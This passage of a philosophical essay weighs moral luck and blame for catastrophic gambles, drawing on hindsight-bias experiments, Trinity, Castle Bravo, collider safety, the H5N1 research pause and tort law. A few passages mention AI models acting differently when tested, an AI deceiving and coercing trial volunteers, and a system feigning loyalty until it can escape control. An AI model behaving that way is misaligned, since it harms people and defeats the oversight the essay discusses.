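Kneer and Machery conclude that there is no real puzzle about luck in results, because hardly anyone who considers both cases thinks that the unlucky person is more to blame. They suggest that the harsher judgments of Anna are errors that people correct when they can compare the two cases.

This is a problem for Michael Moore's claim that we feel more resentment toward people who cause harm because they really are more blameworthy. If we resent them more because hindsight makes them look more careless, our resentment is poor evidence for moral luck. Philosophers also have a harder time saying that "we" find the unlucky driver more blameworthy, since most of us apparently don't after comparing the two drivers.

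But people may have given equal ratings partly because they wanted to seem consistent. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they remembered their answer to the earlier version of a case and repeated it. Someone who rates Anna and Beth one after the other can see what the experimenter is testing and may not want to look unfair.

The wording also matters, because the question was how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", which both of them did. A person who thought that Anna was also to blame for a death could still have given them equal ratings. Kneer and Machery partly avoid this problem by asking a more general question about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind but get different results by chance. After the toymaker case, 83% of participants agreed that the two are equally blameworthy. About three quarters agreed in a separate study of 121 people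 who hadn't read any story first, so the earlier ratings can't be entirely due to the wording or to a wish to repeat an answer.

In two later side-by-side experiments by Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń, about a quarter of people still didn't blame the lucky and unlucky person equally. Most participants in these studies were Americans recruited online, and people in other cultures may judge differently.

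Even if everyone agreed, the experiments would show only how people judge, not who deserves blame. Most Sumerians presumably saw nothing wrong with slavery, but that didn't make it right. Hartman doesn't have to give up moral luck because 87% of people blamed Anna and Beth equally, just as Zimmerman could have kept his view that they are equally blameworthy if 87% had blamed Anna more. Hartman's argument from the three assassins depends on whether the analogy is good.

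### A flood and three remedies

Few people who judge a real disaster can compare it with a version in which nothing happened. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) therefore looked for ways to make people's judgments of a single case fairer. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total.

Their main story is about Ms. Russel, who owns a strawberry farm and houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood, so she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for the workers. Either the river stays low, or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

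In the basic experiment, 169 people read one of the two endings. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely (*d* = 0.66) and that Ms. Russel had less reason to expect a dry year (0.78). They judged her more negligent (0.61) and more blameworthy (0.70), and wanted to punish her much more (1.18). As in the toymaker case, the effect on blame seemed to come from beliefs about probability and negligence, while about two thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the result.

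One remedy was to ask people how likely a flood was before telling them what happened. This helped only a little, and the effect on blame was still 0.56. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those for a second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, they found no significant reduction in the effect on blame or negligence.

Another approach was to give people both possible endings and then tell them which one had happened. This worked better. In the flood story, the differences in perceived probability and negligence were no longer significant, and the effect on blame fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

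The third was to add an expert witness, who told the court there had been a 5% chance of a flood that year. This worked best at correcting people's estimates of the risk. People who read different endings now gave similar estimates and found Ms. Russel about equally negligent. The effect on blame fell to 0.38 and the effect on punishment to 0.63, but neither disappeared, and more than half the participants still put the probability above the expert's 5%.

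The remaining effect on blame means hindsight bias probably isn't the whole explanation. Some people seem to hold the result against Ms. Russel even when they think the risk was the same. The heart operation experiment supports this, since people there also knew the risk and still rated the decision by its result.

Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden in "Hindsight bias is not a bias" (2019), doubt that it is a mistake to raise the estimate of a disaster's probability after it happens. A flood is some evidence that floods are likely. But Ms. Russel couldn't have used that evidence beforehand, so it doesn't make her more negligent.

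### Judging from a world that survived

Most of these experiments compare a bad ending with a harmless one, so they don't show whether the bad ending makes people overestimate the risk or the harmless one makes them underestimate it. Fischhoff's work suggests that both happen. When something didn't happen on Nixon's trips, people remembered giving it a lower probability than they really had. In his main experiment, students who had read one ending were also more likely to say that another had been impossible. People in the lucky researcher's world would therefore tend to underestimate the risk the researcher took and how negligent it was to take it.

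Fischhoff's figures allow a rough guess at the size of the error. If learning the result doubles its odds, people who know that humanity survived a 10% risk would change the odds of survival from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, and put the risk at

1 / (1 + 18) ≈ 5%

If AI had replaced humanity but left people alive to judge, they would double the odds of replacement from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and put the risk at

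2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

The true effect of survival may be smaller, because Fischhoff found that people's estimates change less when the result was likely, and all of his endings seemed less than 90% likely beforehand. So hindsight alone probably wouldn't convince people that a 10% risk had been negligible. It would make the lucky researcher look somewhat less reckless and an unlucky one look much more reckless.

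The lucky researcher may benefit more from people's lack of interest than from lenient judgment. Participants in these experiments read a clear account of what someone did wrong, and even those who read only about a lucky person found fault. In one of Kneer and Machery's studies, such participants rated Beth's conduct 5.2 out of 7 for wrongness. But Baron and Hershey point out that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. If nobody examines the lab's files after a safe launch, people will have no account of the researcher's conduct to judge.

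The best remedy, an expert's estimate of the risk, would also be hard to use. The expert in the flood story could give a single figure, but experts on AI disagree enormously, and each side in a dispute could find one whose estimate suited it. An estimate the lab wrote down before the launch would be better, if the people who wrote it were honest and careful. Asking people to imagine the other ending is easier. Someone judging the lucky researcher could picture the same launch ending with AI replacing humanity, and ask whether their opinion of the decision would change.

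It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a risk to everyone. The experiments' stories involve one victim or a few, and many people are left alive who could be angry about the harm. People might judge a gamble much more harshly if it killed eight billion people rather than three, or they might find the number too large to imagine. If the disaster would leave no survivors, everyone who ever judged the gamble would be in the same position as the participants who read only about Beth.

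## Past gambles with everyone's survival

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists in the United States asked whether the bomb they hoped to build might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. They decided that it almost certainly wouldn't, and three years later they and their colleagues set one off. Everyone who has judged their decision since then knows that the atmosphere didn't ignite, just as people in the lucky researcher's world know that the researcher's gamble ended well.

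### Teller's question

About eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss a fusion bomb, in which an atomic explosion would ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked what the heat of such an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse. If that energy made other nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

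Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, thought this was "a terrible possibility". Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lakeside holiday home. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's story better than the July 1943 date in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

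Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But the two men feared that Germany was building a bomb too, so they continued the project while finding out how big the danger was.

Bethe, who later ran the theory division at Los Alamos, had meanwhile found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and concluded that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed with him.

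### What LA-602 calculated

The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It compares how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gains are larger. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, so anything above 1 was safe.

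Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made pessimistic assumptions. In the most extreme case, any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of one especially energetic reaction. Even then, the air would always have lost energy faster than it gained it. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, fell as low as 1.6, but only at about a hundred billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperatures would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

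They were less confident at the end of the report. They mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström, who also compares Trinity with the release of GPT-4, writes that the test went ahead despite this remaining doubt. But the report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so the people who went ahead were not ignoring its call for further work.

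The correction helps the physicists less than it might seem to. They had no more experimental data in July 1945 than they did a year later. In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions had extrapolated further from known facts.

### Three in a million

The figure most often cited in this story, about three in one million, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about a conversation with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton supposedly said he would not proceed if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was higher than that. The calculated chance was slightly lower, "and the project continued".

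The figure was therefore both a limit on acceptable risk and a rough estimate of the risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Our two researchers' 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

There are good reasons to doubt that Compton said this. Many of Buck's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which led Nautilus to wonder how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood him. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller, in both his addendum to the Bethe interview and *Oppenheimer, Bethe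 and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

If Buck was right, Bethe and Compton differed much as the optimist and the pessimist did. Bethe said he was completely certain before the test that the air wouldn't burn. He also said that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. If we judged them by their beliefs alone, we would have to say that Bethe took no risk with humanity and Compton took a small one, although they supported the same project. But Compton could have asked to see the calculations, and it would be odd if someone with that much responsibility didn't.

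### Does the later proof clear them?

On July 16, 1945, the physicists exploded the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Fermi had offered to take bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe understood this as a joke to relieve the tension. The flash was so long and bright that James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the wartime research, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

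Scientists became surer over the next few decades. In the early 1950s, an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, let physicists measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and the probability was smaller than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, the experimenters weren't told directly what the measurement was for. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

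So the test was in fact safe in this respect. Häggström replies that the people in charge didn't know that, and he is right that a proof from 1979 can't justify a decision made in 1945.

But much of the reassuring evidence was available before the test. Bethe had reached his conclusion by 1942, and physicists already understood the electrical repulsion that keeps nuclei apart. LA-602 assumed a fusion rate about as high as possible, so the missing measurements could hardly have made the danger look worse. If the physicists reasoned the same way before the test, as they probably did, their evidence supported a very low estimate of the risk. They also investigated the doubt, whereas Clifford's shipowner stifled his.

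The way the scientists checked is harder to defend. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord is glad that they took the danger seriously but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review. The people doing the checking very much wanted the bomb to be safe to test, and a handful of scientists from one country decided on behalf of everyone else that they had checked enough. Ord thinks they could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group to work through the problem independently, neither of which would have required telling the enemy anything.

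They may not have told their own government either. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote that he knew of no evidence that they had raised the issue with civilian leaders. Hitler, by contrast, heard of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and didn't get a final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility but sometimes joked about it. Germany's bomb project faded for other reasons, mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

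Compton had weighed the risk against Nazi rule, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the test. The war with Japan still gave the United States reasons to want a bomb, but waiting a few months for another group to check the calculations no longer meant risking defeat by Hitler.

Some outsiders were troubled when they learned of the problem. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman told Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mainly worried that the public would turn against science if it learned the safety argument was flimsy.

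Leaving aside what they later did with the bomb, the Trinity scientists seem to deserve little blame for taking the risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and rather more for letting so few people check that risk. The harmless outcome does not reduce their blame, because Bethe's reasoning would have been just as good if the test had never taken place.

### Castle Bravo

Ord doubts that we should trust even top scientists' calculations this far, because of a mistake they made nine years later. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its main fuel was lithium, which comes in two forms. The designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, so they removed much of the lithium-7. But the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The designers had predicted about 5 megatons, and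 the bomb produced about three times as much, more than a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Fallout reached people on the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, American servicemen on another atoll, and 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. The Rongelap islanders waited about two days for evacuation, and many later developed thyroid disease. One of the fishermen died that September. *Experiment in Annihilation* describes how the blast ended much of the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb tests. The American government paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

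The designers apparently made an honest factual mistake about lithium, but that doesn't excuse everyone involved. The commanders had learned the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable, and they went ahead without evacuating the islanders. With better luck, the yield would have been lower and fewer people would have fallen sick, but that would not have changed what the commanders knew when they gave the order.

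Ord argues that before Trinity we should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major calculation error. He isn't sure the Trinity scientists met this standard, because such an error later occurred in a somewhat similar situation at Castle Bravo. The Castle Bravo scientists made their error even though they had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion.

But the two calculations had different aims. At Castle Bravo, the designers wanted the most accurate yield they could get, and they left out a reaction because they thought it wouldn't matter. LA-602 looked for the worst case and deliberately exaggerated the dangers. At the temperatures a bomb could really produce in air, its safety margin was so large that an error by a factor of three would have made no difference. But LA-602's "less simple" way of burning might have involved a reaction that nobody had thought of, and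 a large safety margin doesn't protect against a process that the calculation omits.

### Colliders and killer strangelets

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory, near New York, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and they published a report in which they firmly ruled out these scenarios. The collider started up in 2000, and nothing terrible happened. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published similar reviews before starting its Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Opponents sued to stop both machines and lost.

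Much of the reassurance about colliders came from cosmic rays, which have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying either. The comparison is inexact because a cosmic ray's debris usually flies off at great speed, while a collider could leave something dangerous almost at rest, where gravity would hold it. CERN's physicists therefore also looked at very dense stars, which would have stopped even fast debris and yet have survived. The survival of the Moon and distant stars is also better evidence than the Earth's own survival, because we might still have been here to notice if they had been destroyed.

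The physicist Adrian Kent (2004), in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, complained that some of these limits were much less comforting than people had claimed. One group of physicists had used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of disaster was less than 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive, that still allowed

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

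and the most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed 60,000. Kent compared these figures with the rules for protecting people from radiation. To be equally strict, he calculated, physicists would have to show that the chance of catastrophe was no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if they gave no weight to future generations.

These limits are upper bounds rather than estimates, so a limit of 2 in 100 million is compatible with a true risk of zero. The Brookhaven reviewers also relied on theoretical arguments. Kent objected to treating the astronomical limits as sufficient by themselves, which the reviewers had also done in their first draft. His objection seems fair, because a risk as high as that limit would mean about 120 expected deaths, and nobody would call an experiment with that expected toll safe.

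The collider physicists handled the risk better than the Trinity scientists in one way, because outsiders could read the safety arguments and find the flaws in them. But in both cases, people who wanted the project to go ahead did much of the checking, and nobody asked the public how much risk it would accept.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A more general problem affects all such calculations. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they really give the chance of it *if their argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

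P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is almost all of the total and about a thousand times what the experts calculated. Improving their figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would be much more useful.

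We can apply this to Trinity. If there was a 1% chance of a serious error in the physicists' argument, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition if there was one, the risk was at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Bethe could reasonably object that the second figure is far too high, since most mistakes in his sums would still have left the air impossible to ignite. It is hard to say who would be right, because the figure concerns what happens when our best theory fails, and the theory can't tell us that. The formula isn't a licence to invent large risks either. Someone could always claim that there is a small chance that physicists are wrong and that opening an umbrella will destroy the world. It matters whether there is some specific reason for concern, as there was at Los Alamos.

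### No LA-602 for AI

People who build AI work under some of the same conditions as the Trinity scientists. They fear that a rival will succeed first, and they assess the danger of their own work while keeping much of the evidence secret. A few of them decide for everyone. Ord warns against pushing the comparison too far, since the world isn't on the brink of total war and these technologies aren't weapons.

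The two cases differ more seriously in how well the risk can be calculated. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which reaction to fear, how much energy it could release and roughly how fast it could go, so they could assume the worst at each step and still get a reassuring answer. There is no settled theory of what a more capable AI system would try to do, or how capable it would have to be to take control from people. A researcher can't use the same method, because the worst assumption about such a system is that it takes over.

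METR's point that Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe is the closest parallel to the physicists' argument that a bomb couldn't heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere. The physicists' conclusion held for more powerful bombs too, but AI models keep getting more capable, so METR's may not hold for later ones. AI models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested, a problem the physicists didn't have with nitrogen.

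People can mean opposite things by "conservative." When Leo Szilard wanted to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret in 1939, Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the chance that it would work. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would work and take precautions. Ord has heard the same misunderstanding between AI developers, who call it conservative to expect slow progress, and safety researchers, who call it conservative to prepare for fast progress.

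AI researchers are harder to defend than the Trinity scientists because they have no accepted theory of the risk. Bethe could show colleagues a calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity has nothing similar to offer, and the lack of a theory is a reason for more caution. It may also make an honest optimist a little less blameworthy, since there is no accepted calculation they should have known about.

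### The bird-flu pause

Biologists have faced a risk more like the risk from AI in this respect. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that terrorists would copy the methods. A resulting pandemic might have killed many millions of people, though probably not everyone.

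American government advisers asked the teams to leave out key details when they published. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments to give governments and the public time to discuss them. The pause lasted a year, during which the advisers changed their minds and both papers came out in full. In January 2013, the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had decided on safety rules, which did not yet include the United States.

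Nobody could calculate the danger from physical laws, and later estimates differed by a factor of millions. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby argued in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier answered that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. His laboratory's precautions may have made it safer than average, but the probability he gave is far smaller than any plausible chance that his reasoning contained a mistake, so a judge shouldn't accept it as stated.

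The pause shows that researchers in a competitive field can stop work they believe in without waiting for a law. For a while, it also kept the most optimistic laboratory from deciding for everyone. AI companies would find a joint pause much harder because they are far larger and have investors to satisfy.

Fouchier and Kawaoka paused their research only after they had made the viruses. If the experiments were unjustifiably dangerous, the pause doesn't excuse the risk they had already taken, although it counts in their favour when we judge what they did next. Their viruses haven't caused an outbreak, and scientists still disagree about whether the experiments were worth the danger.

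## How the law treats dangerous conduct that harms no one

Lawmakers were dealing with moral luck long before philosophers named it. In the *Laws*, Plato proposed that a man who meant to kill but only wounded his victim should be tried as a murderer. He would be spared the death penalty, however, out of respect for the luck that had saved them both from something worse. Modern courts apply many similar compromises.

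### Recklessness without a victim

The Model Penal Code is a set of criminal laws that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962 for states to borrow from. Under the Code, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation.

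Both of our researchers knew about the 10% risk, so a court would mainly have to decide whether the risk was justifiable, which Häggström and Bostrom disagree about. A court that looked only at probability might not consider a one-in-a-million risk "substantial", even if it amounted to 8,000 expected deaths.

The Code also has an offence of reckless endangerment, which a person commits by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody gets hurt. This is close to the risk-imposition view, and it seems to cover the lucky researcher if the risk was unjustified. A defence lawyer could use Perry's objection to argue that the system's design was harmless, so nobody was ever in danger, but the words "may place" make that argument harder to win. The offence covers only the danger of death or serious injury, so it wouldn't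 apply to someone who risked only a loss of human control in which nobody was killed or seriously hurt.

Under the original Code, the maximum sentence for reckless endangerment is one year. If someone dies, the same conduct is manslaughter, with a maximum of ten years. It is murder, with a maximum of life, if the recklessness showed extreme indifference to human life. The Code therefore condemns the lucky researcher, but with a penalty about as severe as the one for petty theft.

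### Failed attempts

The Code gives luck much less weight when people intend the harm. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why we should punish a criminal less because the harm he intended happened not to occur, if he is just as dangerous and wicked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Code prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences. The main exception is the most serious crimes, such as murder, where an attempt counts as one grade lower.

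| Conduct | Maximum if it does no harm | Maximum if it does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to steal a car | 5 years | 5 years |
| Trying to murder someone | 10 years | Life |
| Recklessly endangering someone's life | 1 year | 10 years, or life for extreme indifference |

The two researchers neither wanted AI to replace humanity nor expected it to, so they belong in the last row, where results matter most. It is odd that the law treats a car thief no more leniently for failing to open the lock, yet treats someone who knowingly risks other people's lives much more leniently if no one is harmed.

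Other systems give results more weight. California halves the prison term for most attempts. In England, the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is two years, or life if the driver kills someone, so Nagel's two drivers could receive very different sentences for the same swerve.

### Lewis's lottery

The philosopher David Lewis looked for a defence of this practice in "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). He imagined a state that openly punishes attempted murderers by lottery. Each draws a straw, and those who draw a short one suffer the full penalty for murder, while the rest get off lightly. In one sense they all receive the same punishment, which is exposure to the same risk of a terrible penalty.

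Lewis suggested that we already run such a lottery in disguise, in which the victim's fate replaces the straws. Someone whose attempt has a 50% chance of killing also has a 50% chance of a murderer's sentence. This could explain why equally wicked people serve different sentences without implying that one deserves more blame than another. Lewis wasn't sure that a penal lottery would be just, but this was the best rationale he could find.

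The lottery also adjusts the punishment to the danger. Suppose a reckless driver gets ten years if he kills someone and one year if he doesn't. If his driving has a 10% chance of killing, his expected sentence is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 years

and if the chance is 20%, it is 2.8 years.

This doesn't work for sudden extinction, because no court would be left to punish a researcher who drew the short straw. The expected sentence would therefore never exceed the one year for endangerment, however large the risk. A state could restore the lottery by making researchers draw actual straws after a safe launch, but it would then be hard to explain why it didn't give everyone who had taken the same risk the same sentence.

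### Punishing the choice alone

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend that simpler system in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They think people deserve punishment for choosing to impose risks on others without sufficient reason, and that the outcome doesn't affect how much they deserve. A court would ask what harm someone believed they were risking, how likely they thought it was, and why they went ahead. It would give an assassin who misses the same sentence as one who hits, and it would also sentence our two researchers alike.

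They would also drop the requirement that a risk be substantial. Imposing even a tiny risk is culpable if the reason is bad enough, while imposing a large one may be innocent if the reason is good enough. This approach seems right for a one-in-a-million risk to everyone alive.

Their theory is less helpful in assigning blame within a company. They hold that people haven't committed the culpable act while they think they can still stop the danger. A chief executive who approves a launch plainly gives up that control. An engineer who spends two years on the system might say that someone else made the final decision, but the engineer also gives up control over what others do with the code when handing it over.

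They also think negligence isn't culpable at all, because negligent people don't notice the risk they are taking. Someone who had never thought about the danger would therefore be guilty of nothing. That would reward people for not checking whether their conduct is dangerous, so a law based on this theory would probably need a separate offence of failing to check.

### Why carelessness alone gives no claim

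Tort law lets people sue those who have wronged them, usually for money. Someone worried about AI might hope to sue before a catastrophe happens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's default way of governing the most advanced AI.

According to a test by the American judge Learned Hand, which Kenneth Simons summarizes in Jotwell, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a life is valued at $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $8 billion. A company that could have removed that risk for $1 billion but didn't would therefore be very negligent.

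But normally nobody could sue it for that negligence until it caused some damage. Damages are meant to put victims back where they would have been without the negligence, and people who have lost nothing are already there. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule strictly in 2007 to workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. The workers had developed plaques on the lining of their lungs, which showed that they had breathed in the fibres and might later get a fatal disease. The plaques caused no symptoms, and the judges held that neither the risk of disease nor the workers' anxiety about it entitled them to compensation.

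A man in Hawaii met a similar obstacle when he sued to stop OpenAI from offering its products there until it had made them safer. He argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. According to Midpage's summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the federal court dismissed the case because he hadn't shown a concrete injury of his own, but let him amend most of his claims. A danger that everyone shares equally is especially hard to challenge in federal court, because no one can point to an injury that sets them apart.

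The rule can also be harsh on people who do cause damage. In "Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss" (1995), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shop window on the same street. Fortune hits no one, but Fate runs into a motorcyclist called Hurt and has to pay millions of dollars for his injuries. Both drivers were inattentive for only a second, so Fate's debt is far out of proportion to what he did wrong.

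The size of the debt makes more sense as a measure of Hurt's loss. Someone has to bear that loss, and it seems fairer to put it on a careless driver than on an innocent motorcyclist. But this doesn't explain why Fortune should contribute nothing. New Zealand avoids the problem by compensating accident victims from a public scheme that careful, careless and lucky people all pay into.

### Nobody to sue and nobody to pay

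Waldron's case becomes absurd if Hurt is the whole of humanity, because even a small lapse by a researcher could, in principle, create a debt larger than all the wealth in the world. In practice there would be no debt, because sudden extinction would leave no claimants, courts or company. If people survived but had no control over their future, they might have nowhere to enforce a judgment.

Liability fails as a deterrent even for disasters far smaller than human extinction. If a court valued each life at $1 million, the damages for a million deaths would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders would lose no more money if it killed a hundred million people, so the threat of being sued gives the company no further reason to avoid the larger disaster.

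Insurance doesn't fill the gap, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that existing policies probably cover most liabilities from small AI accidents, but not from catastrophic ones. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The company also thought that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

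### Making small accidents expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, partly because compensation alone wouldn't deter people enough. Weil would use them when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In one of his examples, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes some of them ill. They can be compensated for their injuries, but a more capable system with the same willingness to deceive and coerce people could be far more dangerous.

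Suppose a project has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. That is 800 expected deaths, or $800 million at $1 million a life. Suppose it also has a one-in-ten chance of a revealing accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the company face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would have to add punitive damages of

$800 million / 0.1 = $8 billion

after such an accident. Before the launch, the company would then expect to pay about $801 million instead of $1 million, so it would have good reason to spend heavily on precautions.

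The proposal works like Lewis's lottery, except that people would still be alive when chance decided who was penalized. If ten companies each took the same one-in-ten risk of an accident, on average one would have the accident and pay for all ten. Every company would have faced the same expected bill, even though the result may seem unfair to the one that had the accident.

This approach works only if the risk is fairly small and the accident that reveals it is fairly likely. If that accident had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the punitive damages would have to be $800 billion, which few companies could pay. For the two researchers' 10% risk of killing everyone, the damages would be $8,000 trillion even if the accident had a one-in-ten chance. According to Harvard (2026)'s announcement of a talk by Weil, his framework also requires insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities.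 That would help with risks in the middle of this range, but not with the researchers' risk.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to this use of punitive damages. It would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example above they are 800 times as large. Small harms that go along with the catastrophic risk might also be hard to identify. And a jury's guess about a disaster that never happened would be an unreliable guide to what companies should fix.

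Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that the damages for an accident should depend heavily on how much preventing it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That rule is sensible, but a court would need to understand AI systems very well to apply it.

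The most serious difficulty is that the worst systems may not have small accidents. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a system with more awareness of its situation might pretend to serve people faithfully until it could escape their control. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that liability handles such risks badly if they are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also thinks that if one lab pushed the leading labs to move faster and take less care, holding it liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

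Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, prefers the nuclear power industry's approach. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for harm from any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it, which would give insurers a reason to study the risk and press for precautions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments act as insurers of last resort and charge companies according to the risk they impose. Such a charge doesn't depend on luck, but people would first have to agree on the size of the risk.

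### Duties that begin before any harm

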